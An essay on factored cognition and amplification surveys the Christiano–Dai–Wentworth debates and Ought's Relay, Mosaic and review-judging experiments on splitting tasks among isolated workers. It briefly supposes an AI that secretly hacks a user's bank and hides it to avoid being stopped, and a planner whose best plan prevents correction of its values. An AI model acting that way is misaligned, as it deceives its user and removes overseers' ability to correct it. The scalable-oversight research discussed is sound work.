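Nobody reads more than a line or two, and the brief in step 1 would not get longer even if document A were a novel. The difficulty is now knowing what to look up, as it was when Bob could question Alice. The worker in step 2 had to think of education without having seen the review. A worker who asked only for stated ages would have found nothing.

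Defenders of HCH suggest also giving each worker a pointer to the question above its own, so that a worker who is unsure what a request is for can check. The worker who was told that *The Calamity Club* was a film could have caught the mistake this way, if anything had made it suspicious.

A pointer shortens the brief, but the worker still needs the same share of the context. Judging whether a reviewer's praise is ironic requires reading most of the review, so a worker allowed to open only ten words at a time cannot do it directly. The judgment has to be broken into steps that each require only one such excerpt.

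Christiano thinks such steps exist even for vision, which seems a hard case because people recognise objects at a glance. His evidence is a game he had played three times, inspired by AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's debate proposal. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in an image that the judge cannot see. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first supports this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, and then the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. Workers could classify the image by following the same tree of claims in reverse, with some looking at single pixels, others combining their reports into edges, and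 others combining edges into ears.

The reverse direction takes much more work. The debaters have seen the image and know which ear to argue about, while the workers have to search the whole image for ears. If each claim rests on five simpler ones and the argument is eight levels deep, the judge in a debate checks one claim at the bottom, but the workers have to establish all 390,625, and that covers only the one argument that turns out to matter. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a more recent experiment of this kind, gives the judge 4 of an image's 36 cells, a context share of about 0.11. The players who choose the cells calculate their best moves exactly against that judge, so the small share depends on someone else having searched the whole image.

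A reader of Saunders's essay also pointed out that the game works only for categories that the judge can describe. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two friends who look alike without being able to say how they differ, so a debater arguing over which friend a photograph shows has no simpler claim to offer.

### Skills that work only on the whole input

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, had already made this objection with the example of translation. Someone who has read many English sentences alongside their French versions acquires a skill stored in the brain's connections. The translator can use it only by reading a sentence, and can't write down the rules and so can't divide them among workers. If no worker may read the whole sentence, the skill is unavailable, however many translators take part.

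In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits Dai with the example and does not dispute it, but replies, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway". The quality of translation will fall, and after enough rounds the system may have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the remaining worker an "impoverished overseer".

Christiano can accept this because amplification's goal is narrower than it may seem. As Saunders explains, it is meant to produce an agent about as capable as some known machine-learning method that lacks amplification's safeguards. That method doesn't start out knowing French either and has to learn it from examples. The amplified system would also have to learn French, from examples, dictionaries or human translators, so its workers would need only the general ability to learn from such material. Christiano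 later described the test as whether enough copies of a person who had never learned the task could still work out how to do it. On this view, the system can lose facts about the world because it can collect them again, but the approach would fail if the system lost the ability to work things out.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that other skills besides translation are at risk. A worker has to understand a request before it can split it. Sentences are often ambiguous in ways that only a fluent speaker notices, so a worker with a shallow grasp of the language will read them too literally without realising it. The worker also has to be *corrigible*, which here roughly means helping the user and keeping the user in control. Dai suspects that people do this, as they translate, using judgment they can't inspect. Relearning that judgment from outside sources runs into the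 original problem. Consulting human experts in large chunks may expose them to an attack and lead the system to learn from a corrupted expert, but small chunks may not convey the knowledge at all.

Christiano responded in the discussion by asking less of the workers. Dai had described an AI that is told to make some money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano considers this a failure of competence that is easy to avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it hid the hacking because it knew that the user would otherwise have stopped it. Avoiding that kind of deliberate act takes less understanding of the user than getting everything right. The disagreement is then about whether workers who see ten words can tell when a step would undermine the user's control.

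One of Christiano's own examples suggests that they might not. Suppose a decomposer asks one worker what the user wants, then asks another what behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions look harmless, but the second worker does not know that the values are a guess about a real person who could correct them, so the best plan it can find may include preventing any correction. Christiano's remedy is to ask what to do given that these values are the best guess about what the user wants. The two briefs differ by only a few words and a ten-word worker could read either one, so the difficulty is in knowing that those words matter, which is up to the decomposer.

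The example was also unclear. Dai and Saunders both knew Christiano's work well but misunderstood the paragraph that contained it, and Dai guessed that more than 80 percent of readers had misunderstood it too. Clearing this up took several exchanges, and even then Christiano suspected that a misunderstanding remained.

Dai saw a further problem in repairing such a system. A programmer debugging translation software can look at the output of any part, ask whether it sounds right, and trace the fault from there. Workers who have never used their own feel for the language can't make that check. Saunders suggested starting from a corrected translation and working backward, asking at each step how the inputs would have to change, much as training adjusts a neural network. Christiano instead expected the system to add the failure to its stored experience and learn from it by whatever method it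 uses. Dai objected that if the workers lack some concept from linguistics, the system would have to invent it, and a system that can do that can presumably do science in general. No particular task that looks impossible to divide can then serve as a counterexample, because a defender can always say that the system will discover how to divide it.

### Thinking alone also happens in steps

A worker may need to know a lot to understand a short statement. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, uses an example like "now we have *y* = *a* · *b*". Nobody can judge this statement without knowing what the letters stand for, and the definitions may be pages away. Because any statement may need an unlimited amount of background, Harth measures a statement's difficulty by how hard it is for a particular person to verify, not by its length. A ten-word limit restricts what a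 message contains but doesn't make it understandable on its own.

Harth also argues that dividing a problem is natural. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head will probably think of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. None of these steps takes conscious effort, and the brain finds them because it can't do the original multiplication at once. Similarly, someone choosing a present for a friend asks what the friend enjoys or has complained about lately. Harth concludes that a person who thinks for a hundred years and a tree of people who think for an hour each are both dividing the problem, so if the lone thinker would do better, there must be some other reason.

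One reason Harth gives is that a worker in the tree can switch between asking and answering only so many times in an hour. Good questions depend on earlier answers. A chess player, for example, has to study several lines of play to notice that the opponent's bishop is the real threat before asking how to deal with it. Harth models this by supposing that each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, so that after *t* questions it is (1 + *c*)ᵗ times as great. If *c* is 0.5 and a worker in the tree has time for 20 questions, all of which other workers answer perfectly, the worker's understanding grows about 3,300-fold. A lone thinker who spends five seconds on each question and gains only a thousandth as much from it overtakes the worker after about 16,000 questions, which take less than a day. Adding workers would improve the answers but would not increase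 the number of questions each worker has time to ask.

The numbers are arbitrary, and proponents reply that a worker can begin by asking others how best to approach the problem, so that it does not waste its 20 questions. Harth answers that finding the right questions is about as hard as solving the problem. People usually get stuck because they can't think of another subproblem that would help, not because they lack the answer to a subproblem.

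Harth's other reason is that workers have to put every insight into words. A lone thinker keeps the half-formed impressions that come from hours with a problem, while the tree loses them at every exchange. A participant in another discussion of HCH imagined a scientist who needs a week to absorb all the earlier work, then disappears and is replaced by a successor who needs the same week. Christiano replied that nobody has to absorb it all. Different workers could hold different parts of a theory, and anything that people can state formally, including calculus, can be divided this way. He sees intuition as a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach, and he thinks the slowness of those steps doesn't matter when a model will learn the results. That answer is convincing for calculus, but it is less clear how to formally state a scientist's sense that an experiment looks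 wrong.

Both of Harth's reasons apply more to finding an answer than to checking one. One of Harth's examples is a linear algebra proof split into seven claims, one of which is that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can verify this without knowing what λ stands for or what the theorem is about. But someone who understood the theorem had to find the proof and split it so neatly, which is why Harth was more hopeful about debate than about HCH.

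### The argument from companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, thought the question hardly needed experiments. Companies have always had strong financial reasons to divide thinking well, and in Wentworth's experience anyone who has worked at one with more than a dozen people knows that companies are bad at it. Wentworth expects a business owner who knows the law will usually get a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. The same goes for a product designer who can program, compared with a designer and a programmer. Wentworth also cited a participant's discouraging account of Ought's relay experiment, in which people worked on programming puzzles in short turns.

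An engineer who agreed with Wentworth said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others know. They have to do this because abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simplified description of one part that lets everyone else ignore its details, and it leaks when one of those details turns out to matter elsewhere. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and the best solution to a problem with a chip may be to notice that the customer needs something slightly different. Someone who knows only the laser or only the chip will miss these solutions. The engineer was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not replace the ten.

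Suppose, for example, that people spend 4,000 hours in total on the device, and that each of them needs 40 hours to learn the common background. Ten people working 400 hours each would spend a tenth of their time learning and have 3,600 hours left for the design. A hundred people working 40 hours each would spend all their time learning. The shared background is like a brief that stays the same length however small the piece is, as in the shrinking-piece model.

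Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH but didn't think companies were good evidence against it. Nearly all economic theories of why firms are inefficient assume that people want different things, so employees claim credit, hide mistakes and compete for influence. Most of the inefficiency in these theories disappears without that assumption, and the assumption doesn't hold for HCH, which consists of copies of one person who all want the same thing.

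Wentworth answered that the startups, at around 20 people, had plenty of coordination problems even though colleagues mostly shared a goal and didn't try to game the allocation of credit. In support, another participant described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, yet spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They solved this by charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. From the price, each person could see how much a risk mattered to the others, which nobody had been able to work out by discussion.

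Wentworth added that bad messages can spread even when workers mean well. In a very large tree, some worker will eventually ignore its task and send back an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. Honest workers pass along what seems important to them, so the messages that seem most important reach the top, whether or not they are true.

Dai conceded that working out what others need is laborious, but asked why that should matter when the tree has unlimited free labour. This is a fair reply to many of the problems Wentworth describes, since workers can spend as many hours negotiating as they like, whatever the overhead ratio. It does not solve the engineer's problem, because neither extra workers nor shared goals increase how much any single worker can keep in mind at once about the laser, the algorithm and the customer's needs.

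Others who replied denied that we can learn much about AI from human organisations. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a company has to train every employee in its procedures, while developers can train one model and copy it. The copies could therefore use a far more elaborate way of working together. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought that if it was the reason to expect success, proposals should state it and people should test it. Copying would remove some of the explaining in the engineer's example, since every copy could already know how lasers work and how to write a useful report. But the copies would not already know the particular customer or the laser's faults, which were the details that leaked in that example.

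Shah also noted that amplification can grow far beyond any bureaucracy. If each agent asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human institution has tried. Wentworth replied that organisations generally get worse as they grow, and that anyone can claim a pattern will reverse at sizes nobody has seen. Another critic thought Wentworth had relied too heavily on the comparison with companies, since computer programs or insects might be as good a guide to advanced AI. Programs do show that millions of narrow pieces can work together reliably, but programmers who understood the larger task first decided what each piece needs to receive.

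Part of Wentworth's evidence is weaker than it looks for a different reason. Wentworth observed that a manager at a software company can explain an entire problem in reasonable detail, without dividing it, and the staff will still often build the wrong thing. If so, some of the failures blamed on division would happen without it. The manager never wrote down the missing context, so even a context share of 1 would not have supplied it.

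The two sides were closer on small teams than on large ones. Wentworth expected a small team of John Wentworths to do much better than one alone, and a larger group to do fine, mainly because it wouldn't end up using many of its members. Shah expected a group of Rohin Shahs to do much better than one if they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it, but found it hard to picture a gigantic group. Shah also thought that explaining a problem is hard even between two copies of the same person when only one knows the answer. The copies in this discussion had perhaps 15 minutes each, and no company has tried to operate with employees who can read only ten words.

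## Experiments in which people solved problems in short turns

Ought came closer to such an arrangement than any company. In the second half of 2018, it gave volunteers ten minutes each on programming puzzles in a project called Relay, and usually 90 seconds each on reading questions in a web app called Mosaic. Participants spent about 100 hours in total, split evenly between the two (Ought, 2018). The experiments were small, but they produced one of the few estimates of the overhead ratio for people.

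Ought was a San Francisco non-profit whose mission at the time was to work out how machine learning could support tasks that require thinking and reflection. Its early funding included $525,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and $225,000 over two years from the Future of Life Institute for work on factored cognition. By the middle of 2018, Ought had tried factored cognition only informally, with one person writing and answering all the subquestions. Someone who does both knows what each subquestion is for, so a vague one does little harm. Ought wanted to know how much harder the work becomes when the people answering are isolated from one another.

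### Ten minutes on a programming puzzle

The idea for Relay came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification. He imagined a game played by email. The first player receives a hard programming puzzle and has ten minutes to write whatever the second player should read, and the game continues with new players until someone finds the answer. Shlegeris wanted to know how much this slows people down and how the slowdown depends on the length of a turn. Solving a puzzle this way seemed impossible with ten-second turns and fairly easy with two-week turns.

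Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment for Ought from September to November 2018. Players kept notes in a shared Google document and wrote code in a browser-based editor. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that combines mathematics with programming and checks answers automatically. In one example, the player must find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are 190,569,291 ways, so the player has to find a method and program it. Ought estimated that the puzzles would take one of its players, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes.

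The first player saw only the puzzle. Each later player had ten minutes with the puzzle, the notes and the code. Every player therefore worked on what earlier players had left undone and decomposed the problem for later ones. Relay let every player see the whole problem, and only the time limit kept a player from reading everything.

The two official counts of participants and hours differ slightly. Ought reported in December 2018 that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts, for about 47 hours of work. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, counted 103 volunteers and 48 hours. Both counted 40 puzzles, and the players solved four of them.

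In some chains, the work clearly built up from one player to the next. Players solved Prize Strings in three attempts. It asks how many attendance records over 30 school days have no run of three absences and no more than one late arrival. Seven people made steady progress on Empty Chairs, a more mathematical puzzle, but did not finish it. After 13 attempts on A Scoop of Blancmange, which asks for an area to eight decimal places, the answer was wrong only in the last place.

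The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one line of code. The puzzle was to count the numbers up to a certain size that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, which Project Euler calls pandigital step numbers. The program kept a record of the digits each number contained, and the faulty line marked the first digit as absent. Nobody found the mistake. To see that the line was wrong, a player had to know the puzzle, the purpose of the record and how the rest of the program used it. Finding the bug therefore had a context share close to 1, although fixing it would have taken seconds. The 41 turns add up to nearly seven hours, more than four times as long as Ought expected players to need for even the hardest puzzles.

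By contrast, one participant later described a subtask that needed little context. In a puzzle about prime numbers, earlier players had worked out that they needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The participant could program the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. A one-sentence brief is enough here, because any programmer can look up what a prime number is and the right answer doesn't depend on what the test is for.

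### Notes that take the whole turn to read

The same participant sometimes opened a document of about ten pages with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and what others had tried took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to rephrase the puzzle. This is to be expected, since ten pages of 300 words each take twelve and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

Suppose each player has ten minutes, the puzzle takes one minute to read, and every turn adds notes that take another minute to read. The first player has nine minutes to work on the puzzle, the second has eight, and the tenth has none. Together they can work on it for only 45 minutes, however many people join. If every fifth player instead spends the turn cutting the notes down to one minute's reading, the chain can continue indefinitely, and the players spend about half their time working on the puzzle.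 But this works only if the notes can stay that short as the solution grows, and if whoever shortens them can tell what later players won't need.

Relay's players tried several ways of keeping the reading short:

| Method | How it reduces reading |
|---|---|
| Label notes with square brackets, strikethrough and similar marks | The next player can see which parts to ignore |
| Spend part of a turn tidying the notes and restating the puzzle in simpler terms | A short statement replaces the original puzzle and the history of attempts |
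| Keep a list of tasks, marking which are ready to start and which are still too vague | A player can begin one task without working out the state of the whole problem |
| Write tests for the parts that are finished | Later players can use the code without reading it |
| Decide first what a piece of work must hand back | Whoever does the piece needs to know only the required result |

The chain of 41 might have succeeded if someone had tested its program. Exactly one ten-digit number, 9876543210, fits the puzzle's description, and a program that treated its first digit as absent would have missed it. Anyone who ran this check would have known that the program was wrong, but not where the error was.

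Goldhaber also wanted software that would let a player hide details until the next player clicked on them, as some outlining programs do. This is effectively a pointer. Players could have avoided reading the ten pages without anything being deleted, if they could tell from the visible headings what to open.

All these methods take minutes that a player could have spent on the puzzle, and only someone else benefits. Ought found that a group did well only if its members gave up some of their own progress to leave the next person in a better position. Players usually needed several attempts to learn this. But the 98 players made 281 attempts, an average of fewer than three each, and a smaller number of regulars did much of the work, so most players probably stopped before they had learned how to play.

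### The dispute over what Relay showed

John Wentworth heard a much bleaker account from a participant, who said that the document was mostly useless and that people repeated one another's work and spent each turn catching up. Eventually, according to the participant, one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the entire puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth recalled, with some doubt, that the turns were five minutes long, and he thought the account basically matched the official write-up.

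The bleaker story matches other accounts in part. Goldhaber and Evans also describe messy notes, and in at least one puzzle later players spent their turns cleaning them up. The participant who had faced ten-page documents also confirms that some players spent whole turns reading. But neither account mentions a player who ignored the notes and finished alone, and progress on Prize Strings and Empty Chairs was cumulative. If the bleaker story is right about the other solved puzzles, one player solved each of them alone, so they are not evidence that people can divide a problem.

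Rohin Shah had predicted something like this before anyone played. For Shlegeris's example puzzle, which might take one person five hours, Shah expected a slowdown of more than fifty times, which would require over 1,500 players. Shah thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, but found it plausible that the fifth player would read the puzzle, ignore the first four players and work out the answer, leaving later players to program it.

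Wentworth congratulated Shah on a correct prediction, but Relay could not have confirmed the larger number, a fiftyfold slowdown. At that rate a 20-minute puzzle would take almost 17 hours, and the longest chain stopped after seven hours. Wentworth also recalls telling Paul Christiano that Ought's experiments would inevitably fail, but they spoke in the summer of 2019, months after Relay ended, so this can't count as a forecast of Relay's result.

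The low success rate, four of 40 puzzles, is also compatible with a modest overhead, so it is little help in telling whether the overhead ratio was 2 or 50. The 281 attempts averaged seven turns per puzzle, or 70 minutes. If dividing the work only doubled the effort, a typical puzzle would still need 40 to 180 minutes, and many chains would have ended too early.

Goldhaber and Evans first report that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but later say only that this is probably true of inexperienced players, because they made no rigorous comparison. They did not have the same people solve matched puzzles alone. The participants' skill at such puzzles also varied widely, and some could not have solved them even with unlimited time, so the ten-minute limit may not be why a chain failed.

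In a fair test, each player would solve some puzzles alone and join relays on others of similar difficulty, and every relay would run until it succeeded or reached a limit fixed in advance. Repeating the test with turns of five, ten and thirty minutes would answer Shlegeris's question about the length of a turn. It would also come closer to showing how much context the work needs, since a longer turn allows more reading. Shah would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns, even on somewhat harder puzzles.

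Goldhaber later judged that Relay had not been particularly informative about factored cognition, since the difficulty could have come from the puzzles, the teams or the software. It is better evidence that when players inherit everything earlier players wrote, reading can use up the whole context budget, even though the next useful step may need only one sentence.

### Ninety seconds on a reading question

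Mosaic kept people much more isolated. A participant saw one workspace at a time, with a question and any pointers that came with it, and could answer the question or write subquestions for others. The questions formed a tree, and nobody saw the work in other branches.

Ought at first thought a person could hand out the pieces, but this was harder than expected, so the web developer Zak Miller wrote a scheduler to do it automatically. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same piece, spread the work evenly over the main questions, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them. Each workspace had a time budget, and participants could pass part of it to a subquestion.

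In late 2018, seven to ten people took part in each of seven one-hour online sessions. They came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and they knew the purpose of the research. In all but one session they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In the second session they worked on five questions, each with its own tree of subquestions.

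The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also doubted that the experiments had reached the hardest part of the problem.

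Participants spent part of the time learning how to work together. For instance, they had no settled rule on whether to use all the time allotted to a question or return what they couldn't use well. Early internal trials had asked people not to use all their time or open too many pointers, but Ought dropped these restrictions and let participants do anything the software allowed. It also concluded that it needed mostly the same people each week, so that they could get better at dividing questions. Some of the overhead may therefore have come from inexperience, as in Relay.

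### Limiting the text instead of the time

The first six of the seven sessions had a time limit, usually 90 seconds. Ought later came to prefer a limit on text, which lets people think for as long as they like but can make the context budget several times smaller. A person reading 240 words a minute gets through 360 words in 90 seconds. SAT passages at the time were 500 to 750 words long, so someone who spent the whole turn reading could finish between half and three quarters of one. A limit of 400 characters, about 70 words, allows only 9 to 14 percent.

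Limiting text instead of time makes the results easier to interpret. If a participant fails within 90 seconds, the cause may be missing context, slow reading or slow typing. If the same person fails with 70 words of text and no time limit, the likely causes are that the text left out something necessary or that the person misunderstood it. But a text limit does not limit the overhead, because people may spend ten minutes on a subtask that previously took 90 seconds.

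To reduce the overhead, Ought used *oracles*, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. Oracles answered subquestions that people could clearly have solved by dividing them further, and the other participants worked on those where this was in doubt. If every question leads to five subquestions, through three levels, the full tree has 156 questions. If oracles answer four of every five subquestions, the ordinary participants handle only four questions and the oracles twelve.

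Using oracles to save time depends on someone judging correctly which subquestions are easy to divide. If an oracle answers a question that isolated workers would have got wrong, the experiment makes decomposition look better than it is. An oracle who has read the whole passage may also guess what a badly worded subquestion was meant to ask, and so answer it even though context lost in the hand-off would have made an ordinary worker fail. Once oracles have replaced most of the tree, participants' time no longer measures the effort of the full process.

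### The overhead ratio for people

In the sessions without oracles, reading questions took one to two hours when split into pieces and 5 to 10 minutes when one person worked alone. The overhead ratio of about 12 comes from comparing the two shortest times with each other and the two longest with each other. Comparing the shortest time for each method with the longest for the other gives a range of 6 to 24.

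This assumes that both figures measure total working time, which Ought did not make clear. One to two hours could be the sum of everyone's work on a question, or it could be how long the group took by the clock. For a group of seven to ten people, the difference is large:

| What "one to two hours" measures | Total work per question | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's time added together | 1 to 2 hours | 6 to 24 |
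| Time by the clock, with the group spread over five questions | 1.4 to 4 hours | about 8 to 48 |
| Time by the clock, with the whole group on one question | 7 to 20 hours | 42 to 240 |

Ought attributed the unsolved questions to each session lasting only an hour, which suggests elapsed time, but total working time also fits. Five questions at one to two hours each would need 5 to 10 hours of work, and a session of seven to ten people provided 7 to 10 hours, some of it spent discussing strategy. Even the smallest range is a lower bound, since Ought wrote "at least" and many questions remained unfinished.

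If the figures measure total working time, each question took as much time as 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds, while someone reading alone would have needed three to seven. The estimate doesn't separate the time people spent reading the passage from the time they spent understanding requests and writing subquestions, so it can't show whether a better brief or a smaller context share would have reduced the overhead.

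Mosaic also could not reuse earlier answers, a feature that could make a large difference. Ought had planned to delay extensive experiments until its app could automate work that people had already done. A separate prototype, Affable, could do this. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a very small language in which one can write any computable function. After a person answered the questions for two short expressions, Affable could evaluate every other expression without help.

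This is an extreme case, because a few fixed rules cover every expression. Questions about an essay are less likely to repeat exactly, though many of them involve checking whether one sentence contradicts another. The ratio of 6 to 24 therefore applies when people do every step by hand. A system that stored their answers, or a model that learned from them, could answer each new question with much less work.

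SAT questions may be easier to divide than the problems that amplification is meant for. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who headed Ought, later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in its worked examples, which showed people dividing particular problems, such as estimating a quantity. To go far beyond what a person could do alone, people would have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which Stuhlmüller thought harder to get right. The human experiments never measured the overhead of specifying such methods.

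### After 2018

The experiments settled little, partly because Ought had not designed them to. Ought described them as exploratory at the time, and Stuhlmüller explained that they were meant to provide feedback on the set-up, which changed a good deal from week to week. From March 2019, Ought had people judge finished answers instead. Goldhaber and Evans wrote in 2020 that Ought had decided not to continue Relay for the time being, and invited others to collaborate on related research.

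Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment. A reader who responded to Evans's announcement of Ought's later results had found nothing more recent and asked whether those results were the last. In 2022 Ought's staff were unsure whether anyone outside their project was still studying factored cognition, though they knew of interested researchers at other institutions.

In an experiment on how tools improve as people pass on their methods, participants could tell the next person only a limited amount about how to use a tool. Their methods improved anyway, but passing on a theory of why a method worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that the theory made people stop experimenting too early. Relay's players might have had the same trouble with a confident but mistaken note, even one short enough to read in a few seconds.

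Ought moved from experiments with people to work with language models. Its main product became Elicit, a research assistant that divides a question about the scientific literature into steps such as finding papers, answering from each abstract and combining the answers. Stuhlmüller saw this as a natural continuation of the earlier experiments. In September 2023, Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and transferred most of its staff there (Ought, 2023).

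## Experiments in which judges saw only a fragment of the text

Ought switched from finding answers to judging them in March 2019, partly to avoid what it called "extremely large trees of work". Its shortcuts for finding answers were also already becoming a way to judge them. Oracles could fill in the easy branches, but someone still had to choose which branches ordinary participants should work on. If an adversary chooses the branches, and wins by finding one where isolated workers fail, the exercise is already close to testing whether an answer survives attack.

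Another reason Ought had judges compare answers was that comparisons provide training information missing from worked examples. A worked example shows a model what to imitate, but not how much worse one imperfect imitation is than another.

Judging may also need less context than answering, because someone who has read everything can point the judge to the lines that matter. Ought's next experiments depended on whether a few lines were enough.

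### A music review in 650 characters

In the 2019 game, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read only part of the review, at most 650 characters (about 115 words). Two experts had read all of it, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, while the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared in it.

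The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge, under the same limits, decided which answer was honest. That judge could also ask up to six questions, and the process repeated until each line of questioning reached a judge who chose without asking any.

If every judge uses all six questions, the first layer has 6 subquestions, the second 36 and the third 216. One extreme game produced 42 subquestions, as many as the first two layers combined. Twenty-two people worked on 195 assignments, more than four per subquestion. After more than two months, nobody had chosen an answer to the original question.

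Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch. The experts agree on a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. With three layers of subquestions, this reduces the number of judgments from 259 to 4. As in the game where debaters narrow their argument to a single pixel, this works because the experts already know where they disagree. It also assumes that the disagreement depends on one place in the text, which is not true of every review.

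Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win, but most of the strategies players invented worked only for these rules and these reviews. The more general ideas came from a few people who had thought about the problem at length. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide between the answers, then following that procedure. Saunders also suggested making each expert write out a complete argument in a standard form, so that judges could check it piece by piece. When Ought turned to simpler tests with a fixed argument, it had not shown that the game reliably led to the honest answer.

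### Judging a film review one step at a time

An experiment Ought published in January 2020 used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the full version, the case consisted of several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which had to be quotations too.

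Each judge saw one step of this argument. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. If the judges rejected any step, the main claim counted as false.

The experts wrote arguments about 51 reviews, of which 49 had enough judgments for the main analysis. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on three versions of each argument:

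| | Claim alone | Claim with quotations | Claim with subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per argument | 1 | 1 | 4.2 on average |
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted (recall) | 2 of 25 (0.08) | 9 of 25 (0.36) | 10 of 24 (0.42) |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The first two columns add up to 51 reviews rather than 49, an inconsistency in the published figures. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50 percent for both true and false claims. Quotations helped, but the additional layer of subclaims made a difference of only one true claim and one false claim, and Ought did not conclude that it helped.

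These accuracies are optimistic because Ought chose the rule for accepting a step after seeing the data. The rule specifies which of a step's judgments to use, from the most doubtful to the most confident, and how high that judgment must be. For each version of the argument, Ought picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 percent of accepted claims true. In the version with subclaims, the rule used nearly the lowest judgment on each step and required it to exceed 23 percent, so one very doubtful judge could cause an argument to be rejected. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

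The results depended so much on the settings because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50 percent even when the claim was false.

Under the weakest-step rule, wrongly rejecting a single sound step is enough to reject a true claim. If judges make independent mistakes and accept each sound step with the same probability, a recall of 0.42 over 4.2 steps means they accepted about 81 percent of sound steps. A recall of 0.9 would require 97.5 percent. Ought hoped that arguments five layers deep would eventually work for longer texts. At the same rate of branching, such an argument has about 150 steps, and judges who accepted 97.5 percent of sound steps would accept only 2 percent of true claims.

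A judge of quotations read up to 200 characters of evidence and 200 of rebuttal, a context share of 0.08 for a 5,000-character review. A judge of subclaims could see up to 600 characters. If each step had one judge, the judges would read about 1,900 characters in total, less than half the review. With the seven or eight judges used per step, the total was nearly three times the review's length. None of the judges had to search the review, because two experts had already read all of it.

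Several other choices probably favoured the method. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's aim and wrote claims that suited an argument of this size. Many participants judged more than one step of the same argument, so some may have known more than they should have, although Ought excluded judgments from anyone who reported this.

### Evidence that no short quotation can carry

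The false claim about a group of high-school activists came from this experiment. In Ought's account of such cases, the claim is more than 60 percent likely given only a quotation such as "rich kids angry at their parents", but less than 10 percent likely given the whole review as well. The rebutting expert knew this but could quote only about 200 characters, and the evidence was scattered over some 5,000.

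A rough calculation shows why one quotation may not be enough. A probability of 60 percent is odds of 3 to 2 in favour, and 10 percent is odds of 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review must shift the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. If that shift comes from ten independent and equally informative passing remarks, each one shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.3. A rebuttal with room for two of them lowers the claim's probability from 60 percent to 47 percent, which leaves the judge undecided.

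Evidence of this kind could still be divided among workers. Ten workers could each estimate the weight of one remark, and someone could combine the estimates, much as workers combine the parities of separate strings. The weakest-step rule could not do this, because it depends on finding one bad step and doesn't add up small doubts. Combining the estimates also requires each remark to mean something by itself, which irony can prevent.

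Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims, each with its own quotations and further rebuttals. If other judges had checked a 42-character claim such as "The activists are adults in their twenties", a judge could rely on it and would need to see very little of the review. The scattered evidence would still have to convince the judges who checked the claim. In some of Ought's cases the difficulty was smaller, and a 300-character quotation would have been enough.

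To study why judges accepted false claims, Ought used a more ordinary rule, under which a step passed if the 25th percentile of its judgments was above 50 percent. Accuracy was then just under 0.6, and judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of the nine, judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no support, and in eight a step was too complicated. Ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to three. Scattered evidence was not the main reason judges accepted false claims.

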